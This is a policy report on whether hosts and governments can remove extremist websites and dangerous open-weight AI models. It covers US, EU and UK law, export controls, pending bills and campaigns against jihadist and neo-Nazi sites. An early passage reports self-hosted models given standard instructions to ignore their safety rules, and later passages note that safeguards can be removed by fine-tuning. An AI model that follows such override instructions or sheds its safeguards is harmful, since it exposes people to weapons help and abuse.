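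SentinelLABS could not classify 16 to 19 percent of the hosts, depending on the method, or roughly 28,000 to 33,000 machines. A campaigner might not know whom to contact about these.

The models were much more concentrated than the machines running them. Meta's Llama was the most common family, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2, in the same order whether the researchers counted hosts, observations or days online. SentinelLABS calls this a "governance inversion", in which a few developers supply the models but responsibility for using them is scattered over thousands of homes and offices. Pressure on those developers might affect which models people download next, but it would not affect the copies already running.

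More than 48 percent of the hosts advertised tool-calling, which lets a model operate other software as well as answer questions. At least 201 gave the model standard instructions to ignore its safety rules. The real number is probably higher, because the researchers could only read public instructions.

The scan also undercounts self-hosted models. It could not find machines that kept Ollama's default setting, and it did not look for similar programs such as vLLM. It would be unlikely to find a model that a careful group wanted to hide.

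### Chinese models inside American companies

Businesses also run open-weight models on private systems that an internet scan would miss. In April 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives began asking American companies about their use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen published the findings on 20 November. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which announced the findings, describes an inquiry into where the models come from, how they are trained and how companies acquire them. The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor.

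According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help Airbnb with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and a customised Qwen model summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The article also reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 each to run.

Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. At the $5,000 threshold, all 25 of DoorDash's model families could have cost as little as $125,000 to run, which would be easy to overlook in a large company's accounts. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that Chinese models were already widely used across the American economy but that much of this use was hard to track. Three companies are too few to show how common such use is.

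The nationality of a model's developer can be a poor guide to who could stop the model from running. Airbnb, for example, runs Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Alibaba cannot switch off those copies, but American authorities could deal directly with Airbnb or the company that runs its servers.

Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen warned that removing Chinese models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. They based this on the experience with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecoms equipment makers. A House committee warned about both companies in 2012, but American carriers kept buying from them, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment.

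The evidence suggests that AI models take less time to replace. Companies can replace software without sending crews to thousands of radio towers. The House Homeland Security Committee said that replacing AI models "can take months of work", and DoorDash estimated six months for one model that was part of a larger system.

Finding every copy could still take years. The committee pointed out that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The chairmen recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. This could help a company find a particular model in products it had bought, if its suppliers filled in the list honestly.

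The table compares the concentration of companies and countries at each layer.

| Layer | Companies covering most of the activity | Countries | What the count measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public repositories | One, Hugging Face, in the available counts; the shares of ModelScope and others are unknown | United States and France | Copies and downloads |
| Accounts that publish models on Hugging Face | Nine, with 51 percent for models up to a year old | China and others, including international groups | Downloads |
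| Developers of leading open language models | Two, Alibaba and Meta, with about 70 percent | China and the United States | Downloads |
| Developers of open models used through OpenRouter | Two, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, with 58 percent in January 2026 | China | Use |
| Closed models behind APIs | Probably a handful, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; company shares unknown | Mainly the United States | Use |
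| Ollama machines open to the internet | No small group; large cloud companies have 32 percent | 130 countries, with just over 30 percent of machines in China | Running copies |
| Models on companies' private systems | Unknown | Unknown overall; the United States for Airbnb's Qwen models | No overall count |

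## Choosing a legal ground: what obliges a host to remove a site or a model

Hosts can remove almost anything under their own terms of service, but few laws oblige them to. The strongest American laws apply because of who the customer is, regardless of what the customer publishes. They work well against a terrorist organisation's official website but less well against AI models, because the developer of a dangerous model may not be on any government list and strangers can repost the file.

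### Websites of designated organisations

A designated organisation is a group on an official government terrorism or sanctions list. American hosts have to consider two main lists, the State Department's and the Treasury's.

The material-support law, 18 U.S.C. 2339B, makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support or resources" to a foreign group on the State Department's list. Congress defined the phrase to include almost any property or service, which covers website hosting. The maximum prison sentence was 15 years in 2010 and is now 20, or life if someone dies as a result. Prosecutors have to prove that the host knew whom it was serving, and that it knew of the group's designation or its terrorism. A host that doesn't know a customer is a terrorist group therefore does not break this law, but a campaigner's notice can give it that knowledge. McNeal, then a law professor at Pepperdine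 University, told Congress in 2010 that a company that continued its services after such a notice would arguably be breaking the law.

The legal basis for the Treasury's list is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict transactions during a declared emergency. President Bush used it on 23 September 2001 to block dealings with 27 targets, including al-Qaeda, and to let officials add more. American companies may not provide anyone on the list with "services of any nature whatsoever". The Treasury can fine a company without proving that it knew about the listing. The potential civil penalty was $250,000 when McNeal testified. Officials can also order a host to stop providing the services, or demand its customer records.

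IEEPA, unlike the material-support law, exempts "informational materials" such as books and films. The exemption comes from the Berman Amendment of 1988, which Congress extended to intangible material in 1994. A group could argue that it covers their website. McNeal answered that terrorist groups also use their sites to raise money, recruit and train, so the government can treat the sites as tools.

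Three months before McNeal testified, the Supreme Court had ruled on the material-support law in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. Some Americans wanted to teach two designated organisations, the Kurdish PKK and Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers, to pursue their aims peacefully through international law. The Court held by six votes to three that Congress could prohibit even this, partly because help with peaceful work frees a group's resources for violence. But the law covers only support given to a group or in coordination with it, so anyone may praise the PKK independently. A company therefore provides a service to the PKK if it hosts the group's official site, but not if it hosts an admirer's blog.

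Despite these powers, McNeal said that no prosecutor had brought a material-support case against an internet provider. He thought this was because most companies wanted to cooperate and the rest gave in when threatened with prosecution. Prosecutors had instead charged the people who ran the sites. In 2004 they charged Babar Ahmad, a British man, with using websites to recruit and raise funds for fighters in Afghanistan. One of the companies that served the sites was in Connecticut. The closest case to one against a host involved satellite television. In 2009 a New York court sentenced Javed Iqbal, a businessman, to almost six years in prison for selling transmission services to Hezbollah's channel, Al-Manar.

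The absence of prosecutions may also mean that officials rarely tried. In December 2006, the Treasury designated Hamid al-Ali, a Kuwaiti cleric who had supported al-Qaeda in Iraq. Two days before the hearing in September 2010, McNeal found al-Ali's website still online, with calls for jihad. It was registered through a service in Portland, Oregon, and hosted on a British company's servers. Designation alone had not removed the site after nearly four years, because somebody still had to enforce the law against each company.

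### Sites run by supporters and unlisted groups

The State Department's terrorism list covers only foreign groups, so it leaves out American neo-Nazis and QAnon. The First Amendment limits what officials can do to remove the websites of unlisted groups, because it protects even the advocacy of violence in most circumstances. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish such advocacy only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed, which is rarely true of an essay that someone may read next month.

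The First Amendment restricts only the government, so Cloudflare was free to drop the Daily Stormer. But a court would almost certainly have stopped an official from ordering Cloudflare to do so.

Private lawsuits pose little threat to hosts. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that someone else provided. It also protects hosts that remove material in good faith. It defeats most claims for damages, but it would be no defence to a material-support charge because it does not apply to federal criminal law.

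Victims of terrorism have also sued companies for helping terrorists. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of Nawras Alassaf, who died in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub, sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. The companies knew that Islamic State used their services, and the family said they did too little to stop it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that the family had to show that the companies consciously took part in the attack, and that offering the same service to everyone was not enough. The Court left open whether a company could be liable if it gave terrorists special help or had a closer connection to a particular attack.

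*Taamneh* made it much harder for a campaigner to credibly warn a host that it could owe large damages if it does not act. The same reasoning would probably protect a model repository that lets anyone upload files on equal terms. The ruling did not change the criminal law, and the Treasury can still fine a host for serving a listed group.

Section 230 may protect a company less when it runs a model itself, because courts could decide that the model's replies are the company's own material.

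### McNeal's "cyber embargo"

American law has little direct effect on a foreign host, which is why Palestinian Islamic Jihad's main site could stay online by moving overseas. McNeal proposed pursuing such hosts through their business with American companies.

Under the plan, campaigners and prosecutors would first drive terrorist sites off American servers. The government would then warn the foreign companies that hosted them next. It would list any company that refused to drop a site as a "designated cyber supporter", and American firms could no longer do business with that company. A large telecoms company on the list would lose its American internet connections and financial services, which McNeal expected to be worth far more than one terrorist customer. Diplomats would then persuade other countries to adopt the same list. The remaining sites would end up in a few places, such as Iran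 or Libya, where investigators could watch them more easily.

McNeal thought the diplomacy was manageable because nine friendly countries had 95.58 percent of the world's domain registrars. His own counts give a slightly lower figure. He listed 476 registrars in the nine countries, out of 522:

476 ÷ 522 = 91 percent

The difference comes from Canada, whose 124 registrars are 24 percent of the total, not the 28 percent he gave. A more serious weakness is that a site could replace a lost .com address with one under a country's domain, such as Iran's .ir.

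Congress never created the "cyber supporter" category. McNeal thought it might be enough for the Treasury to use existing sanctions aggressively, since it could already list companies that gave terrorists technological support. He wanted the new category mainly because listing a company freezes its American assets, and a small foreign host may have none.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected to taking down extremist websites at all. In its statement for the same hearing, *Strategy for Countering Jihadist Websites*, Murphy, Macleod-Ball and German (2010) argued that an official would have to decide which sites to censor, and that no fair rule could separate controversial speakers from dangerous ones. They pointed to earlier emergencies in which the government had punished dissent, including the Palmer raids on suspected radicals after the First World War. They also thought takedowns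 would fail, since closed sites reopen elsewhere, and would deprive investigators of a source of information.

McNeal wanted officials to notify a host before doing anything else, so that nobody would be punished for an innocent mistake, and he relied on existing lists. This narrows officials' discretion over websites, but the government still decides who goes on the lists. It also doesn't stop a cautious host from removing lawful material to avoid trouble, a problem McNeal acknowledged.

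### One-hour orders in the European Union

Under an EU regulation that has applied since June 2022, an authority in any member state can order a host to remove terrorist content within one hour. The order covers the whole EU and applies to foreign hosts that offer services there. A host that systematically ignores orders can be fined up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover.

The definition of terrorist content includes material that encourages terrorist offences, recruits people to commit them or gives instructions for making weapons, with exceptions for journalism, education, research and art. The author does not have to belong to a designated organisation. A host normally gets 12 hours' notice of the procedure before its first order, and can challenge the order in court afterwards.

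An American host would have a strong First Amendment objection if the US government tried the EU approach. That approach would have saved time in a case like the Nicholas Berg video, although thousands of people can still copy a video in the hour it allows for removal.

It is unclear whether the regulation covers AI models, because it mainly concerns text, images, recordings and live video. A model that can explain how to build a bomb doesn't store the instructions as text but generates them when somebody asks. A regulator could argue that the weights are instructions in another form, but the same argument would apply to many general-purpose models whose safeguards users can remove.

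### Copyright and model licences

Copyright is the most familiar ground for removing a file from an American host. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects a host from liability for its users' infringement if it promptly removes material after receiving a valid notice. The user can dispute the notice, and the host can then restore the file unless the copyright owner sues. Meta sent such notices after its LLaMA weights leaked in 2023.

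Only the copyright owner or its representative can send a takedown notice, so copyright is of little use against a model whose developer wants people to have it. A set of weights may also have no copyright owner, because American copyright protects human authorship and a computer calculates the weights during training.

If copyright does protect weights, the developer of the original model could use it against some fine-tuned variants. Many licences restrict how people may use or sell a model. For example, Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*), and a company that ignored this term might face a claim from Moonshot. Many other licences allow almost any use and would give the developer no such claim.

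Writers, musicians and photographers might also object that a model contains copies of their work. In November 2025, the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs because it did not store them. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics that they had memorised. Even if other courts follow the Munich ruling, copyright owners' claims would depend on whether a model contains copies of their work, not on how dangerous it is.

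### Sexual-abuse imagery and the models that make it

Most laws on sexual imagery apply to the images, not the software that makes them. American law bans child sexual abuse images, including computer-generated ones that look like a real child, and requires online services to report those they find. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, covers intimate images of adults and children published without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, it has required platforms that carry users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

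Under this law, a repository may have to remove an example image from a model's page but could leave up the model that produced it. Another image of the same person could then appear online the next day.

The British government proposed to ban the tool as well. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, included an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering an image generator designed to produce child sexual abuse material, with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition includes information in electronic form, which appears to cover weights and the small add-on files that modify them. Because possession is enough, the offence could apply to someone with a private copy as well as to a distributor.

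The offence covers only generators made or adapted to produce abuse images. An ordinary image model would remain legal even if criminals could misuse it. This distinction works for a file that its author advertises as a way to make abuse images. It would be harder to apply to a model trained on general pornography that also produces abuse images when asked. A similar offence for biological weapons would also be hard to write, because a model trained to help with vaccine research could contain much of the same information as one made to help build weapons.

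### US export controls on weights

Export controls limit what American companies can send abroad. On 13 January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of the most powerful models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains, the rule excluded models whose weights were public. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it.

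The exclusion reflected the general principle that the export regulations do not apply to most published software or technology. Just Security argues that controls on open models would be easy to get around in any case, because they would be meant to keep public information from particular people. A rule of this kind could not have removed Llama or Qwen from Hugging Face, though it could have stopped an American company from sending its private weights to a foreign customer.

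The Commerce Department still has other powers over closed models. On 12 June 2026, it required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. The department used an "is informed" letter, which can impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. Lawfare notes that officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that Anthropic announced the shutdown on 12 June.

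No website takedown has worked this thoroughly. One letter to one company removed two models worldwide, and no user had a copy to restore.

The letter's legal basis was doubtful, however. The regulations treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that sending a prompt and receiving an answer is probably not a release, because the user never sees the weights or the source code. The government might reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on huge numbers of its answers. The essay compares this with reverse engineering ordinary software. The regulations do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a release of its source code, even though people can reverse engineer the program with enough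 effort.

A user sued on 23 June, and Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes a later arrangement under which the Commerce Department relaxed its restriction on Mythos. The government has since extended its controls to computers. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that a November 2026 rule requires some overseas data centres to identify the customers who use their American chips.

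As of December 2026, the Commerce Department can try to restrict a particular closed model by letter, but published weights remain largely outside export controls.

### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the White House considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese open-weight models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability. Repositories and cloud companies cannot easily guarantee the security of a model that someone else trained, so many would probably have dropped Chinese models altogether.

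The Commerce Department also considered adding Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which Axios says would effectively cut off American access without a licence. Axios may be overstating the effect on weights, because the list mainly restricts what people can send to a company, and downloading a public file sends nothing to its developer. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, has continued to publish weights on Hugging Face since Commerce put it on the list in January 2025.

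Treasury sanctions would go further, because they prohibit most dealings with a listed company, including providing services to it. Hugging Face might then have to close the developer's account. It is less clear that Hugging Face would have to delete copies uploaded by other people, and the Berman Amendment could exempt the weights as informational material. In 2020, two federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok.

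Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that both sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for Chinese companies that covertly distilled American models on an industrial scale, according to *White House draws new AI line on China* (Axios, 2026). This ground concerns theft, so it would not cover a dangerous Chinese model trained without such distillation. By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight company on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

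Congress has been more cautious. Sharma finds that every restriction it has enacted on Chinese models works through government purchasing. One requires DeepSeek's models to be removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days. She thinks a ban on downloads might be unlawful.

The administration's own framework for reviewing advanced models also does not restrict open models after release. The framework is unpublished, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it states this explicitly. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also opposes a ban, but argues that developers of open models should have the same duty to reduce risks as everyone else. They would have to do so before release, while they still have the only copy.

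### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives regulators the clearest power over a dangerous model. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can also demand safety measures if an evaluation finds a serious risk at European level. Fines can reach 3 percent of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

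The law applies to foreign developers that offer models in the EU. It also applies to open-weight models, although developers of less powerful ones are exempt from some paperwork. An order to withdraw a closed model could end European access within hours, but people who had already downloaded an open-weight model would still have their copies.

These powers target developers, and a repository is usually only a distributor. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, can make hosts liable for illegal content they knowingly leave up. The Commission or a national regulator might argue that weights under a withdrawal order are illegal content and that Hugging Face must therefore delete other users' copies, but no court has settled this.

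Someone who fine-tunes a model to remove its safeguards will normally not take on a developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model generally takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 9 million hours of processor time, the threshold would be 3 million hours, and removing safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that.

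### Three American bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress for regulating the most advanced models, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but the comparison mentions no power to recall weights that are already public.

The **MONITOR Act**, a bill Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This could stop a dangerous open-weight release if the developer obeyed American law. A licence requirement can't restrict weights that are already out, though it might apply to the developer's next version.

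Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards. The original version, announced in July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), had sponsors from both parties. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* describes a power in that version to suspend a model's development or deployment. "Deployment" might include a developer's continued distribution of weights from its own page, but is much less likely to include a copy posted by someone unconnected to the developer.

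**The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, which could discourage them from publishing weights. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

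This emergency power comes closest to a takedown order. It would take effect almost immediately, while most of the SAFE AI Act would wait 18 months. An official could probably use it to make an American developer shut down an API or delete its own weight files. To use it against a repository, the official would need wording that clearly covered companies that only distribute a model. Using it against Alibaba would require Alibaba's cooperation.

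### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

Any American order to delete published weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge. Two well-known precedents support treating computer files as speech, but neither settles the matter.

The first began when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program. The government classed encryption as a weapon and required a licence. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal trial court held in 1996 that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was protected speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, by two votes to one, that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on publication. Cryptographers used source code to explain their ideas, as mathematicians used equations.

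The panel stressed that its ruling was narrow and did not cover all software. The full appeals court then agreed to rehear the case, so the panel's decision no longer counted as precedent. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place.

The second dispute began in May 2013, when Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, posted files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol. People downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the group to take them down because posting them might be an unlicensed arms export. Defense Distributed complied, but copies kept circulating on file-sharing sites.

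Defense Distributed sued in 2015. The trial court refused to suspend the restriction, and in 2016 an appeals court upheld that refusal by two votes to one. The majority thought the possible harm to national security outweighed a temporary limit on speech, and did not decide whether the files were protected speech. The dissenting judge thought the government was censoring lawful information. In a 2018 settlement the government agreed to allow publication, but several states sued to block it.

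In 2020, the Commerce Department took over responsibility for most of these gun files, under a rule that controls those ready to go into a machine and produce a gun, even after publication. The government can therefore make an exception to the usual freedom for published material, and it could try to write a similar one for weights that pose a particular danger.

Supporters of open models can draw on *Bernstein*. Researchers publish weights to share their results and let others test them, and a licence requirement would let officials decide in advance what researchers may publish. A model and its outputs are also arguably informational materials, according to Harvard Law Review's essay.

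The opposing argument is that weights are more like a finished machine than an explanation, because nobody writes the numbers by hand or can learn much by reading them. The gun files that the 2020 rule covers are similar, since a printer can use them without anyone understanding the design. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code was speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

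A middle position seems most likely. Under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), which McNeal also relied on, the government may restrict expressive conduct if the restriction serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and limits no more speech than necessary. An order against one model, backed by tests showing that it gave real help with biological weapons, would have a fair chance under this rule. A ban on all Chinese weights would be much harder to defend. The government would also have to explain how deleting one copy would reduce the danger if thousands of others remained.

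### A website and two models compared

Suppose an American company hosts three things. The first is the official website of a foreign group on both American terrorism lists. The second is an open-weight model that the group fine-tuned to answer questions about explosives. The third is a powerful new model that can help people make a biological weapon. Its author has published the weights and isn't on any list.

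| Ground | Group's website | Group's fine-tuned variant | Unlisted author's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material-support law | Yes, once the host knows | Yes, once the host knows | No |
| Treasury sanctions | Yes, subject to the exemption for information | Yes, subject to the same exemption | Only if the Treasury lists the author |
| EU one-hour order | Yes, if the content meets the definition | Unclear | Unclear |
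| Copyright notice | Only from the owner of copied material | Perhaps from the original model's developer | Only from someone with a copyright claim |
| Laws on sexual imagery | Only for such images | Only if adapted to make abuse images, under the British proposal | The same |
| US export controls | No | Generally not, once published | Generally not, once published |
| EU AI Act | No | Unlikely, because the modification is small | Yes, against the developer |
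| The three US bills | No | Unlikely | Mainly before release |

Hosting the website and hosting the variant's weights are almost the same case under American law, because in both the host is providing storage to a designated organisation. If the group had an account with an API provider, the provider would likewise have to close it after learning whose it was.

If someone unconnected to the group downloads the model variant and uploads it from a new account, the host of that copy is not serving the group. Under *Humanitarian Law Project*, the material-support law does not cover someone who acts independently of the group. The same is true of a copied website, but a copied model is more likely to stay useful without the group.

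The unlisted author's model may be by far the most dangerous of the three, yet no American law clearly obliges the host to remove it. Federal law makes it a crime to distribute information about weapons of mass destruction intending that someone use it for violence, but an author who published the model for research would not have that intention, and neither would the host. The European Commission could order the author to withdraw the model, but the order would do little if the author were anonymous or ignored it. A campaigner would have to persuade the host to remove the model under its own rules.

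## Getting a website's host to act: notices, publicity and company rules

When no law obliges a host to remove a website, a campaigner can still ask it to apply its own rules. The procedure usually goes like this:

1. Identify the company that hosts the site.
2. Record the evidence, with page addresses, dated screenshots and a translation if the host may not know the language.
3. Match the evidence to a law or to the host's acceptable-use policy, which lists what customers may not do with the service.
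4. Send a notice to the host's abuse department.
5. If the host refuses or does not reply, go to the press or to another company that the site depends on.
6. Allow the site's owner to appeal, in case the campaigner or the host has made a mistake.

Aaron Weisburd started a campaign called Internet Haganah in 2002 and ran it from his home in Illinois. According to Tucson Weekly, he and his volunteers researched a site, looked it up in Whois (the public record of who registered an internet name or address), and then tried to persuade the host to remove it.

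The choice of rule matters because companies' policies differ. ADL's *Keeping the Lights On*, which covers events up to May 2026, notes that Amazon's cloud business and the hosting company Vercel both prohibit customers from promoting terrorism. Cloudflare bans incitement to violence in material it hosts. Its policy for sites that only use its security services is much narrower, and mainly excludes sanctioned groups and content illegal in the United States. When ADL's researchers reported extremist sites to Cloudflare, the form had no category for terrorism, and the closest was "Violent Threats and Harassment".

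Complaining can also be risky. Cloudflare used to pass complainants' names and email addresses to the sites they complained about, as ProPublica's *How Cloudflare Helps Serve Up Hate on the Web* reported. In December 2016 the owner of the Daily Stormer published some of these details and threatened "consequences", according to MEMRI. Cloudflare later allowed anonymous complaints in some circumstances.

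If the host does not act, its suppliers may. The American Center for Democracy reports that the carrier Level3 alerted one of its clients, a web host, to a site belonging to Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Two days later the site was down, and the host had removed two more of the group's sites.

### What the campaigns achieved

MEMRI's campaign has the clearest result. In July 2007 it held a briefing in Congress called "The Enemy Within", at which two representatives, Gary Ackerman and Mike Pence, urged American hosts to stop serving jihadists. MEMRI had asked 50 companies about sites on their servers, and 32 of them removed the sites:

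32 ÷ 50 = 64 percent

This is MEMRI's own count. In his written testimony three years later, Al-Hadj said the removals took place within two weeks, but according to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs transcript, he told the hearing they took one week. He did not name the companies, give the number of sites or explain why the other 18 companies did not act. Few campaigners can get members of Congress to make their case in public, so ordinary emails would probably have succeeded less often.

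The briefing led MEMRI to set up a committee of politicians, former officials and Nobel laureates to notify other hosts. Its fastest reported success came in November 2009, after an army major killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. MEMRI reported that a company in California hosted the website of Anwar al-Awlaki, a preacher who had praised the killer. According to Al-Hadj, the company removed the site within two hours.

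Internet Haganah claimed a much larger total, more than 600 sites. One was Mawsuat.com, which had a diagram of an attack on a motorcade and a recipe for a chemical weapon. GoDaddy, a large American host and registrar, shut it down after hearing from Weisburd, according to the Illinois Times. We can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many sites he reported.

Weisburd also helped journalists expose hosts. He traced films promoting Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, to servers in Dallas owned by a company called The Planet. Bensman reported that the same company had recently hosted three Palestinian Islamic Jihad sites and Hamas's monthly magazine, and still hosted two Hamas sites and two al-Qaeda sites.

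The Counter Extremism Project, an American campaign group, has written to registrars as well as hosts. On 26 March 2018 it wrote to the registrar Namecheap about Muslims.Network, a new social network for supporters of Islamic State (Roth, 2018, *The Powers Behind the Web*). Namecheap withdrew its service the next day.

Enom, another registrar, refused a similar request about the website of Kata'ib Hizballah, an Iraqi militia on the US terrorism list. Its lawyer replied that the company could not be sure the customer was the listed group, just as it would not suspend every customer called John Smith because one John Smith was under sanctions. Roth answered that Kata'ib Hizballah was not a common name and asked whether anyone else might plausibly have registered it, but Enom did not reply.

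Tech Against Terrorism works more quietly, giving infrastructure companies the background and expertise they need to deal with terrorist-operated sites. It has identified more than 300 of these sites since 2021, but that figure doesn't measure how many were removed. It has also found that hosts and other infrastructure companies set a higher threshold for removal than social media companies do.

### Why some hosts act and others do not

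Many hosts do not know what is on their servers. Al-Hadj told Congress that American companies were unaware of jihadist sites because their staff could not read them. Web Hosting UK, which was on Anonymous's list of hosts, told International Business Times UK that it had too many sites to monitor easily. Weimann told MIT Technology Review that large providers remove sites only if somebody tells them about the abuse. These companies are the easiest to persuade, because a notice with a translation gives them the information they lack.

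Reviewing complaints also costs money. Cloudflare's *Transparency Report* for the second half of 2025 shows how its response varied by type of complaint. The figures below cover only material that Cloudflare itself hosted.

| Type of complaint | Received | Led to action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 258,592 | 177,864 | 69 percent |
| Copyright | 121,681 | 67,941 | 56 percent |
| Threats | 176 | 7 | 4 percent |

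Cloudflare automated most of its decisions on phishing and copyright, and the typical automated response took less than an hour. Complaints that a person had to review took a median of 154 hours, or more than six days, including the time allowed for notifying the customer. Some complaints about threats may have been incomplete or concerned material Cloudflare had already removed, so the low figure for threats does not necessarily mean that it ignored valid complaints. But Cloudflare has a financial reason to avoid careful reviews, since most of its customers pay nothing and even a short investigation may cost more than the customer brings in.

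Some companies refuse on principle to act. In 2013 Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote, "A website is speech. It is not a bomb." He thought providers had no duty to monitor speech or judge whether it might cause harm. Cloudflare has since made exceptions, and its explanations for them show how hard the principle is to apply consistently.

### The Daily Stormer and 8chan

In August 2017 the Daily Stormer mocked Heather Heyer, who had died when a neo-Nazi drove into people protesting against a far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. Marzouk writes in *Cloudflare terminates service to Daily Stormer* that GoDaddy dropped the site after a public outcry, and that Google and the software company Zoho also acted against it.

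Cloudflare followed, but gave a different reason. Prince wrote in *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer* that the "tipping point" was the site's claim that Cloudflare secretly supported its ideology. The company's terms allowed it to drop any customer at its sole discretion.

Prince immediately argued that his own decision was dangerous. He wrote that customers should be able to know the rules in advance, and that courts and legislators had more legitimacy than companies to decide what people could publish. He also disclosed that the first requests to drop the site had come from hackers who wanted Cloudflare to stop protecting the site so they could attack it. In an internal email he called the decision "arbitrary", according to Fortune (2017).

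Cloudflare came closer to applying a rule when it dropped the forum 8chan in August 2019. The man suspected of killing 20 people in El Paso appeared to have posted a statement there just before the attack, as had the Christchurch mosque gunman and a suspect in a synagogue shooting in California. Prince wrote in *Terminating Service for 8Chan* that Cloudflare would tolerate offensive sites but not platforms that had directly inspired tragedies and were "lawless by design". He conceded that 8chan might not have broken the letter of the law, and he expected another company to help it return.

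By August 2022 Cloudflare had changed its mind about both decisions. It said that after each one, authoritarian governments sent it many more requests to drop human rights groups, often quoting Cloudflare's own reasons. It compared its security services to a telephone company, which does not cut off customers for racist remarks, and to a fire department, which protects homes regardless of the owner's character. But the next month it blocked Kiwi Farms, citing an imminent threat to life. In 2025 it reported no voluntary terminations.

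Critics have attacked Cloudflare for doing too much as well as too little. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, warned in 2017 that others would use the same tactics against people its supporters agreed with. Fortune reported that the EFF was especially concerned about registrars and security companies, because they often have few competitors and little claim to be publishers.

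ADL thinks Cloudflare uses neutrality to avoid responsibility. It argues that forwarding complaints to the host achieves little because many extremist sites use "bulletproof" hosts, companies that attract customers by ignoring complaints. It also points out that Cloudflare's servers keep temporary copies of the pages they deliver.

Tech Policy Press' *Is a Tech Company Ever Neutral?* criticises infrastructure companies more generally for making reactive, opaque decisions without citing rules they had already published. This is the fairest criticism of the Daily Stormer decision, and Prince largely made it himself. A published ban on terrorist sites would warn customers and give campaigners a rule to cite.

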